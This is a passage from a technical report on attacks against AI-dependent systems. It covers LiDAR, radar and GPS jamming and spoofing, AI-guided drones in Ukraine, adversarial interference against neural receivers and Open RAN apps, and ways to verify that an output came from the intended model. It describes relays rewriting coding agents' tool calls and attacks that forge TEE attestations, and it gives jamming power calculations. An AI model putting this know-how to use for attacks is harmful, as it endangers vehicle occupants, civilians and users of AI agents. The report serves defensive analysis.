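To create a believable false vehicle, an attacker has to imitate the radar's signal and keep the false echo consistent over time. Jamming is simpler because strong noise can hide real echoes without imitating the radar's signal. The jammer's signal also travels only one way, so it falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles, whereas an echo from a small object falls to a sixteenth. This advantage shrinks as a car approaches an obstacle with a jammer on it, and at close range the echo may become strong enough to detect again.

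Emergency braking and blind-spot warnings often rely on radar, so both kinds of attack could matter for ordinary cars as well as self-driving ones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that hiding an object requires a strong signal and that creating false direction readings requires precise control of angles. The radar spoofing attacks in their review also assume a vehicle that detects objects by radar alone, so they are weak evidence about vehicles that compare radar with cameras and LiDAR.

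### Which errors reach the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 121 papers and traced how an error in a sensor would pass through the rest of a vehicle's software. They judged each attack by how precisely it controls the error, how long it lasts, how large the error is and how close it appears to the vehicle. The stages of a typical self-driving system treat errors differently:

| Stage | Errors it often absorbs | Errors that can get through |
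|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | An object missing from one sensor but visible to another | Errors in the sensor that the software trusts most |
| Tracking | An object that vanishes or appears for a single frame | Errors that continue over many frames |
| Prediction | Small false movements of a parked car, if the software doesn't predict parked cars | A steady false movement towards the vehicle's path |
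| Planning | Distant objects and many misread signs | An obstacle that appears or vanishes close ahead |

If an attacker keeps a false car visible over many frames and makes it seem to move, the prediction software may forecast that it will cross the vehicle's path, and the planner may make the vehicle brake hard. The attacker can do this with a false car at medium distance, which is easier to create than one directly in front of the vehicle.

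Errors in a vehicle's estimate of its position can spread further, because several stages use that estimate. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world laser attack to mislead a LiDAR-equipped robot about its location over a long drive. A car usually has less than a metre between its side and the lane marking, so even a small error could take it out of its lane.

Late data can do similar damage. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data, but not the camera images, by one second in recorded traffic scenes. Their detector, which combines data from both sensors, then missed a vehicle only 10 m away. Some earlier attacks caused delays of more than eight seconds by overloading the detection software.

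*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) explains that sensor fusion relies on at least one sensor usually giving reliable information. Researchers have rarely tested how well this works against an attacker. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed, only four had been tested on systems with sensor fusion, so the other 55 may be less dangerous than their success rates suggest.

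The review is a qualitative judgement by experts, so it can't give the probability that an attack would cause a crash. It also leaves out driving systems in which one large model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, with no separate tracker or planner to absorb an error.

### Why missing points can look like an open road

A LiDAR pulse that hits nothing within range produces no echo. If a jammer hides a car's echo, the LiDAR may produce the same data for that direction as it would if nothing were there. Software that looks for groups of points then finds none and reports no obstacle, so the planner treats the lane as free. Scattered points can have the same effect because they don't form a group that resembles a car.

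Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed this on a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 m from an inflatable model of a car. When they used high-frequency removal, the software switched from following an object to driving forward, and the vehicle hit the model. The vehicle travelled at up to 5 km/h. Its software detected objects using LiDAR points alone, so it had no camera data to compensate for the missing points.

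In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued. This response was fail-safe, whereas the response to the missing car was fail-dangerous. However, a sudden stop on a busy road could still lead to a collision.

A partial loss of data, as in Hallyburton and Pajic's experiment with the missing barrel, may be more dangerous than a total one. Engineers can easily write a rule for a sensor that stops sending data, but a gap in otherwise normal data is ambiguous.

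One remedy is for the software to distinguish space that the sensor has measured as free from space for which it has no data. The planner could then slow the vehicle before it enters an unknown area. But many pulses return no echo in normal driving, for instance because they go into the sky or hit a dark or shiny surface. A vehicle that stopped for every gap in the data would be hard to use, and anyone with a jammer could halt it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest slowing down when the LiDAR data becomes unreliable, as human drivers should in fog.

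### How close the experiments come to real roads

The experiments differ so much that their success rates are not comparable:

| Experiment | Distance | Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser against a moving LiDAR (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) | Up to 110 m | Precise automatic tracking | Up to 60 km/h, human driver, flat private road |
| Laser against a vehicle running Autoware (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) | Up to 40 m | Precise automatic tracking | Up to 5 km/h (missing car) or 15 km/h (false wall), private road at night |
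| Radio interference with a moving LiDAR (Jin and colleagues) | Up to about 4 m | Rough aim by hand, 50 W amplifier | Below 10 km/h |
| Radio interference with a camera (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | About 5 cm | No aiming, 3 W amplifier | Laboratory, scenes on a screen |
| Coloured strips in driving images (Liao and colleagues) | Simulated | Simulated | Recorded images |

The tests of the laser attack came closest to normal driving, but a person drove the car in those at 60 km/h, which measured only whether the attack could hide a pedestrian or add a false wall to the LiDAR's data. The tests with driving software were run at 15 km/h or less. No experiment in the table combined high speed, working driving software and several kinds of sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect the crash they caused at 5 km/h to be possible at higher speeds. That is plausible for a vehicle that relies on LiDAR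 alone, since the attack hid the pedestrian just as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h.

They also argue that sensor fusion is far from enough of a defence, because driverless vehicles depend so heavily on LiDAR. Their Autoware test can't show whether this is true, because the attack only had to overcome one kind of sensor. Commercial robotaxis compare several sensors and may have protections that their makers haven't published. Jin and colleagues likewise haven't tested their attack on a commercial vehicle.

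## Jamming satellite navigation and radio links that AI systems depend on

Cars, robots and drones use signals from navigation satellites to work out where they are. The satellites are about 20,000 km above the ground and their signals are extremely weak when they arrive, so a small radio transmitter can disrupt reception from many kilometres away. The laser attack on a moving car's LiDAR, by comparison, worked from up to 110 m away. Many of these machines also need a radio link to an operator, or to a model on a distant computer, and an attacker can jam that link too.

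### How little power it takes to drown out GPS

Engineers measure received power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Adding 10 dB multiplies the power by ten, so 1 W is 30 dBm. A GPS signal arrives at about −128.5 dBm, or roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ W.

Suppose a 1 W transmitter operates 10 km away on the main civilian GPS frequency, 1,575 MHz. If nothing stands in the way, its signal weakens only because it spreads out. This free-space loss, in decibels, is

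L = 32.44 + 20 log₁₀ d + 20 log₁₀ f,

where d is the distance in kilometres and f the frequency in megahertz. Here L = 32.44 + 20 + 63.95 ≈ 116.4 dB, so the interference arrives at 30 − 116.4 = −86.4 dBm. That is about 42 dB above the GPS signal, or 16,000 times as strong. Doubling the distance costs the transmitter only 6 dB.

The calculation leaves out terrain, antennas and receiver processing. Hills and buildings weaken the interference, and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026), a study of false navigation signals aimed at connected cars, adds a random loss for such obstacles to its own calculation. A transmitter that easily reaches a drone overhead may not reach a car in a valley. A GPS antenna usually faces the sky and picks up less from the horizon, but an attacker can use an antenna that concentrates power on the target.

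Receiver processing makes the largest difference. Even without a jammer, thermal noise in a receiver with a bandwidth of 2 MHz is about −111 dBm, well above the GPS signal. The receiver can still detect the signal because the satellite repeats a known code, and the receiver can add up many repetitions. Over 20 milliseconds, the length of one data bit, this raises the signal by about 46 dB relative to noise spread across the band. If interference is initially 42 dB stronger than the signal, the signal ends up about 4 dB stronger than the interference. A receiver 10 km away would therefore not necessarily fail, but 4 dB is a thin margin for a receiver on a moving vehicle.

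### A missing position and a false one

Jamming usually leaves the receiver without a position, which the navigation software can detect, whereas spoofing produces a wrong position that looks valid. If a spoofer makes a delivery drone's receiver report a position 200 m too far east, the autopilot flies 200 m west to compensate, and its map then shows the drone on course.

Jamming and spoofing also affect a receiver's measurements differently. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) explains that jamming steadily lowers signal quality as received power rises, while under spoofing the quality stays high for the amount of power received.

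The same distinction applies to other radio links:

| Link | Effect of jamming | Effect of spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | No position, or an unreliable one | A wrong position that looks valid |
| Control link from an operator | Commands stop arriving | The vehicle obeys false commands |
| Link to a remote model | Answers arrive late or not at all | The device acts on false answers |

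Encryption and authentication can stop an attacker from forging commands or answers, but they don't help against jamming, which keeps genuine messages from reaching the receiver. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer whose unit used both jamming and forged commands. For a time, the unit could send Russian drones a false command to reconnect to their operator. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

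### What a vehicle does without satellite navigation

Most vehicles can estimate their position for a while with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The software adds up the accelerations to get a speed and adds up the speeds to get a distance, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of

e = ½ b t²

after t seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, puts the estimate off by 18 m after one minute and 1,800 m after ten.

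The effect of jamming satellite navigation depends on the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that ground robots can also track their movement by counting wheel turns, and that self-driving cars compare sensor data with detailed maps because they need to identify which lane they are in. Drones can't use wheel turns, but they use inertial sensors to stay level, and one common flight program makes corrections up to 400 times a second. A drone that loses satellite navigation can therefore keep flying steadily while it drifts off its route.

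A camera can slow this drift. In visual odometry, software follows features such as corners and edges from one frame to the next and calculates how the vehicle has moved. Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, says its version at first worked only below 30 m because the camera found too few usable features from higher up. The company says it has since extended the limit to 300 m. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports Skydio's account and describes the situation at about the start of 2025.

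Visual odometry still accumulates errors, since each position estimate builds on the last. Map matching can remove them by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's description of drones that match roads, rivers and the shape of the land against satellite pictures loaded before the flight. The method probably works poorly over open water or fresh snow, in fog, or where the ground has changed since the picture was taken. It also makes the camera and the stored map more attractive targets.

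If none of these methods gives a good enough position, the vehicle can stop, land, turn back or continue on its last course. An attacker who knows which it will do can exploit that. The officer who spoke to Laichter and Moroziuk described Russian drones that return to the last place where they had a stable signal. The officer's unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. The officer also showed them maps on which Russian drones avoided the unit's position after it deployed its jammer. Both accounts come from the people operating the equipment.

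### Image recognition for the last part of a drone's flight

The war in Ukraine has pushed both armies towards drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming.

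CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area of 200 to 300 m around a valuable target. An FPV drone therefore tends to lose its pilot just as it arrives. Onboard image recognition shifts the moment when the drone needs its pilot to a point outside this area:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it in the video and locks onto it. CSIS gives the average range for recognising a target in combat as 1 km.
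2. One program on the drone follows the target's image from frame to frame, while another steers.
3. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the image it is following. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a small module of this kind and told CSIS that it cost about $50 to $100. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the company's drone flies the last 500 m by itself, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it. The head of the company's testing team told NPR that such drones are hard to jam. NPR watched the drone follow a car along a dirt road in an October demonstration, but its account mentions no jamming during the test.

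Many people in the war agree that the guidance technology helps, but nobody has measured by how much in a controlled comparison. CSIS reports that it raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several interviewees from the military and manufacturers confirmed these figures, but the manufacturers sell the technology and the military wants more of it. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without it, so their gain would be much smaller.

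The 80% figure also predates most of the drones. The official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 offered it as a prediction. By March 2025, developers were claiming it, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* report (2025), in which the commander of a National Guard drone unit described mixed results.

Success rates also depend on which missions are counted. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that the team succeeded in only 20% to 30% of the missions its commanders requested. That figure includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical faults or interference, and a guidance module can't help with those.

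The evidence that armies adopted the technology is better. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of such systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. A pilot told Reuters that a recent strike at 20 km would have been impossible without such a system, while people in the industry said the software often still needed improvement. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers announced serial production of a comparable drone in May 2025.

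Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian article from June, explains that pilots still fly the drones by hand and leave only the last part of the flight to a neural network. The pilot therefore needs a working link for most of the flight, so Axe's claim that AI guidance has largely solved the problem of jamming is too strong. Some Russian jammers cover much larger areas than the portable ones, and hills or buildings can also cut the link before the drone has a target. One widely used system partly addresses this with a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

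Once the drone has locked on, jamming the control link can no longer pull it off course, but smoke, decoys or camouflage might. CSIS says that AI can tell some decoys from real targets, but that developers must keep retraining the models as the other side changes its methods. The drone will probably hit a tank, but its guidance may not be precise enough to hit a weak point. If the link is gone, the pilot can't call off an attack on the wrong target.

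Some drones are guided through optical fibre instead of a radio link. The drone unrolls a thin cable, several kilometres long, that carries its commands and video. A jammer can't disturb the cable, and the pilot keeps control until impact, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share of drones guided this way at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, though these figures are best treated as rough estimates.

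### Long-range drones over Kyiv

Long-range drones have changed in a similar way. Russia's Shahed drones, which it calls Geran, originally used satellite navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported in October that some of them now navigate with stored images of the terrain, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser.

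On 2 December 2026, after an attack on Kyiv killed at least nine people, Beskrestnov wrote that the city had two areas of jamming, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. He added that drones with autonomous guidance were still getting through and hitting the city practically "at random". UNITED24 Media published his remarks in *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

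Drones that don't use radio signals can plausibly fly through jamming, but both reports rely on one adviser to a government that is at war and needs imported missiles to shoot these drones down. If the hits really are close to random, jamming may still protect particular buildings by forcing the drones to use a less accurate method, though this does little to protect the city's people as a whole.

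### When the model runs somewhere else

Drone manufacturers put the model on board because the link was unreliable. Many civilian devices do the opposite, sending data to a large model on a remote server and waiting for its answer. As with the bank's payment program, the outcome of jamming depends on what the device does when no answer arrives:

| Device | What jamming interrupts | Fail-safe response | Fail-dangerous response |
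|---|---|---|---|
| Robot steered by a remote model | Steering commands | Stops after a short wait | Repeats the last command |
| Car with its own driving software and a remote helper | Advice in unusual situations | Stops in a safe place and waits | Guesses and drives on |
| Security camera with remote recognition | Images sent for analysis | Raises an alarm and stores the images | Treats silence as "nobody there" |

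Even a fail-safe response takes time. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and waits half a second for an answer travels 1 m before it starts to brake. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause needless stops whenever the network is briefly slow.

Weak jamming that destroys only some messages can delay answers instead of blocking them, because the device sends the lost messages again. CSIS mentions video delays of two to three seconds for drone pilots, long enough for a vehicle at 60 km/h to move 33 to 50 m. A device can guard against outdated answers by checking when the model's input was recorded and rejecting answers based on input that is too old.

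A small backup model on the device is the more thorough remedy. Ukrainian manufacturers train small models on small datasets so that they can run on cheap chips. A robot or camera could also run a small model, but it will usually handle fewer situations than the large one it replaces.

### Noise and shaped interference against learned receivers

Radio equipment increasingly uses machine learning. A signal classifier, for example, identifies the type of transmission it receives. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses one that sorts signals into 24 types, including FM and several digital formats. Other neural networks do part of the receiver's job, converting incoming waves into bits.

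An attacker can disturb these systems with plain noise or with interference shaped to mislead the neural network. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, compared the two in simulations of a 5G link. The receiver gets

r = h · s + n + δ,

where s is the transmitted signal, h describes how the path changes it, n is ordinary noise and δ is the attacker's interference. The researchers set the energy per bit 5 dB above the noise density, a ratio of about 3.2, and limited the total power of δ. They then counted how many blocks of data the receiver failed to recover.

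Standard methods of shaping δ did no better than plain noise. These methods follow the gradient, like the attack on images described earlier, but here the gradient had to pass through an error-correcting decoder that revises its estimate of each bit over ten rounds. When the decoder is already confident about a bit, a small change in its input hardly changes its output. The gradient therefore shrank by more than four orders of magnitude and was almost useless for guiding the attack.

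This made the receiver look robust when it wasn't. Saini and colleagues got around the problem by shaping the interference against the neural network's bit estimates before they reach the decoder, or by including the decoder's early rounds, where the gradient is still large. The table shows how strong each kind of interference had to be before the larger of their two receivers lost half its blocks:

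| Interference | Power relative to the wanted signal |
|---|---|
| Shaped against the bit estimates before decoding | −10 dB (10%) |
| Shaped against all rounds of the decoder | −5 dB (32%) |
| Plain noise | −1.5 dB (71%) |

The most effective shaped interference needed about one seventh as much power as plain noise. At −8 dB, where plain noise had no visible effect, the shaped interference destroyed 63% of the blocks on this receiver and 29% on the smaller one. It also worked on simulated radio paths other than those the researchers had computed it for. Much of its power fell on the reference symbols, which the receiver uses to estimate the path and which always come at the same points in the signal.

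In these simulations, the attacker knew the receiver's weights and had perfect timing, and the interference reached the antennas unchanged. A real transmission would bounce off buildings and arrive distorted. Saini and colleagues therefore describe their result as a weakness of the receiver, not as an attack that works over the air.

Shaped interference has also worked in simulations of a system whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) reports that, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, interference as strong as the noise raised the block error rate by 119.7%. Three earlier shaping methods raised it by 49% to 73%.

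An attacker with enough power can transmit continuous noise instead of using these methods. *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (2026) describes continuous noise as a far more likely attack on mobile networks than jamming aimed at particular control signals, which requires synchronisation and detailed knowledge of the system. The same reasoning applies to shaped interference, whose lower power would mainly help an attacker who has to run a transmitter from a small battery or wants to avoid discovery.

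### Mobile networks managed by AI

Some mobile networks use machine learning to control their base stations. In an Open RAN network, outside companies can supply small apps that do this. *SAJD* (2025) describes one that reads measurements such as signal quality, data rate and block errors. A neural network uses them to detect interference, and the result can change how the base station encodes its data. A slower, more robust encoding loses fewer blocks when a jammer is active.

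In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked such an app through the network's own software. The attacker is another app, malicious or compromised, that can change the shared measurements. It observes the victim's inputs and outputs, trains a copy of the victim's model, and uses the copy to compute small changes to the measurements that cause errors. In the terms used earlier, the attacker tampers with x on the host machine, without transmitting any radio signal.

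The controller has to react within a second, but the attack took 1.4 to 4 seconds to compute a separate change for each input, so 64.5% to 87.5% of the inputs went through unaltered. The researchers solved this by preparing in advance a single change that worked on many inputs. The largest version they tested cut the classifier's accuracy to 37.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

They then switched on a real jammer in a test network. Without the attack, the app recognised the interference and the network adapted its encoding. Tampering with the measurements disabled this response, so the network kept a fixed encoding, lost more blocks and carried less data.

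In a separate test on an emulator, false measurements led an energy-saving app to switch off two of six extra-capacity cells at peak time, and data rates dropped suddenly. Two common ways of hardening a model against adversarial inputs did not stop the attacks. Checking the apps' certificates and signatures isn't enough either, since a signed app can contain malicious code or have too many permissions. An operator can block this tampering more directly by giving apps read-only access to the shared measurements.

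## Verifying that an output came from the intended model

The relays that rewrote tool calls and the malware that rewrote the bank's fraud score succeeded because the receiving program never checked where its data came from. Several methods add such a check, but they don't all prove the same thing:

| Method | What a passing check shows | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The holder of the provider's key signed this tool call | Provider and user |
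| Sealed relay | The relay runs reviewed code that passes data on unchanged | Relay operator and user |
| Proof of computation | A particular set of weights produced this output | Provider and user |
| Activation fingerprint | The text is consistent with a particular model | Provider, and a checker who has the model |
| Statistical audit | A service's answers resemble the official model's overall | User only |
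| Signed model or firmware | The file is the one its developer signed | Developer and operator |

### Signing the tool call

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed a signature scheme called sign-c. The provider puts a gateway in front of the model, and the gateway signs each response. The user runs a small program, called a shim, beside the agent, and the shim checks the signature before the agent acts. For session s and turn t, the gateway signs

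b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))),

where q is the request, c is the part of the response that the agent executes, H is a hash function and κ converts its input to a standard form. The shim calculates the same four values from the request it sent and the response it received. If they differ from the signed values, it discards the response.

The scheme needs a standard form because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing when they convert a response. For a response, κ keeps only the tool calls, in order, and the flag that indicates why the model stopped. Each call consists of an identifier, a tool name and arguments. In the simplified example below, only the arguments vary:

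| Version | Arguments that reach the shim | Standard form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | `{"command": "pip install requests", "timeout": 60}` | `command=pip install requests;timeout=60` | Accepted |
| Relay reorders the fields | `{"timeout":60,"command":"pip install requests"}` | `command=pip install requests;timeout=60` | Accepted |
| Relay changes the package | `{"command": "pip install reqeusts", "timeout": 60}` | `command=pip install reqeusts;timeout=60` | Rejected |

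The first two versions have the same standard form and therefore the same hash. The misspelt package name gives a different hash, which the relay can't sign without the provider's secret key. The relay can't reuse an older signed command either, because the session and turn would be wrong. The hash of the request stops the relay from altering the question and returning the signed answer.

A relay might remove the signature so that the shim treats the response as an ordinary unsigned one. To prevent this, the shim uses key pinning: it stores in advance a list of which providers sign their responses and which public key each one uses. It can fetch this information directly from the provider's website, or its developer can build it in, much as browsers come with a list of sites that require encryption. The shim rejects any unsigned response from a provider on the list. The relay can still refuse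 to forward responses, but the user will notice. If the relay's operator also supplies the shim, pinning offers no protection, because the operator can pin its own key.

Luo and colleagues measured a median of 2.97 milliseconds of added work per call, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to answer. The shim rejected every altered response from their coding experiments. On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate fell from 74.6% to zero, and the agent completed 80.9% of user tasks, compared with 87.2% without an attack.

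The shim wrongly rejected none of 694 honest responses, so its false rejection rate on similar traffic is probably below 0.43%. The test covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not responses that arrive in pieces and have to be reassembled, or relays that translate between providers' formats, both of which are common. The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves, so no provider has yet shown that the scheme works in its own service.

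The signature covers tool calls but not prose, so a relay could change the model's explanation to recommend that the developer install a malicious package by hand. Signing the prose as well would prevent this, but when Luo and colleagues tried it, every reformatted response failed the check. The signature also identifies the key holder rather than the model, so a provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model could sign that model's tool calls with the same key.

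### Sealing the relay in protected hardware

AEGIS, a design from June 2026 described in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, needs no help from the provider. It runs the part of the relay that handles prompts and answers inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the relay's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Accounts and billing stay outside. The design works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews it, builds it and records the hash of the result, called the measurement.
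2. At the start of a session, a program on the user's machine sends the TEE a random number. The TEE returns an attestation, signed by the hardware, that contains the measurement of the running code, the random number and a hash of the relay's TLS certificate.
3. The user's program checks all three values. The random number rules out an old attestation, and the certificate's hash ties the attestation to the current connection. Only then does the program send the prompt.
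4. The relay forwards the request unchanged to an address fixed in its code and returns the response unchanged. The operator's other software receives token counts for billing but no text.

The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without a TEE. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. All 300 requests in a test with three real providers succeeded.

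The user has to be able to review the code, because an attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program can be trusted. The core of AEGIS is only 851 lines long. The researchers planted ten faults in a small test version. Codex found eight of them, and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but someone who wanted to hide a fault would probably choose a less obvious one.

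AEGIS keeps the text of prompts private and protects the integrity of answers, whereas sign-c needs an optional encryption layer to keep prompts private. But the operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and earlier research has reconstructed text from this information. The operator also chooses the provider from a fixed list. Because AEGIS treats the provider as honest, it can't detect whether the provider has substituted another model.

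### Attacks on TEEs

All of this depends on the hardware keeping its secrets, and AEGIS excludes physical attacks from its guarantees. Researchers published several of them in 2025 and 2026, along with an attack that needs only software:

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device between the memory module and its slot | Secrets from protected memory |
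| TEE.fail (2025) | A device on the memory connection, under $1,000 | The key that signs Intel attestations |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit to install a $159 device | False attestations on Intel TDX |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines | Read and write access to protected memory and false attestations on AMD SEV-SNP |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that when server processors encrypt their memory, the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value under the same key. Someone watching the connection to memory can therefore recognise repeated values. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign an attestation for any program.

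One of their targets was a language model interface built with software from the company Phala. They ran it without any protection while it passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation checks. For NVIDIA's check, they presented an attestation from a different computer. A relay operator who did the same could read and rewrite everything while users' checks still passed.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that prevents new data from reaching memory. The processor can verify that data is encrypted but not that it is current, so it accepts the old data. The researchers used this to give a virtual machine they controlled the measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's system then signed the false measurement.

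Updates can't easily fix these problems. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. Intel and AMD also consider attacks on the memory connection to be outside the scope of their TEEs. Some operators have responded by proving that their machines are in a guarded data centre, or by accepting only processors they know are in one. These measures don't protect against insiders, devices installed during shipping, or access that a government compels.

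XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack of the same name, which guarding the data centre doesn't stop. The attacker redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device they control. The startup checks then pass even though important memory protections are still switched off.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can also redirect a user from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine without the user noticing. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. AEGIS also ties its attestation to the connection, so it may have the same weakness.

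None of these attacks targeted the Nitro platform that AEGIS runs on. The relay's operator rents a machine from Amazon and would need help inside Amazon's data centre to attach anything to the memory. Users therefore mostly trust Amazon instead of the operator, which is probably a large improvement over trusting an anonymous reseller. A relay whose operator owns the servers offers much less protection, even if its attestation is valid.

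### Proving the computation

Neither a signature nor a sealed relay shows which model the provider ran. A cryptographic proof of inference can. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights W without necessarily revealing them. It then proves for each response that

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the random seed that determines how the model chooses its words, and F is the model's calculation. A relay that changes y makes the proof fail. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

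Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers v and test whether

A(Bv) = Cv,

which takes about 3n². For n = 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the checker draws each number in v from a million possibilities, a wrong C passes at most once in a million tries. Proofs of inference use more elaborate versions of this idea, which work even though the checker has only a commitment to the weights.

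The checker has little work to do, but the provider has to convert every step of the model into equations and commit to the intermediate results. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that ordinary inference isn't exact enough to prove, because rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. The provider therefore has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

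Costs have fallen quickly. In the table below, the GPT-2 figures come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the Llama 2 figure from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the last two from Solberg:

| Model | Parameters | Proof system | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | DeepProve, 32 processor threads | 104 s for 16 tokens |
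| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | DeepProve, 32 processor threads | 526 s for 16 tokens |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | zkLLM | 388 s for one inference |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Sable, one GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | FlashProve, one GPU | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |

The table shows rough scale, not a ranking, because the hardware and the claims being proved differ. A proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. A provider could accept that overhead for occasional high-stakes answers, but hardly for every step of a coding agent.

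The two systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, as well as the random choices and the point where the model stopped. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it uses a looser rule and still accepts a reply that somebody has cut short.

Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, removes that limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

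Converting a model to whole numbers changes some of its answers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary model on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. Two newer Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The user gets strong evidence about the converted model, which differs slightly from the one the developer originally tested.

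Proving only part of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a provider that first commits to the whole computation and then proves randomly selected layers. The researchers tried this on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Checking almost any layer will reveal that the provider substituted a completely different model. But if the provider alters only one layer out of 80 and the checker picks eight, the check will miss the alteration nine times out of ten.

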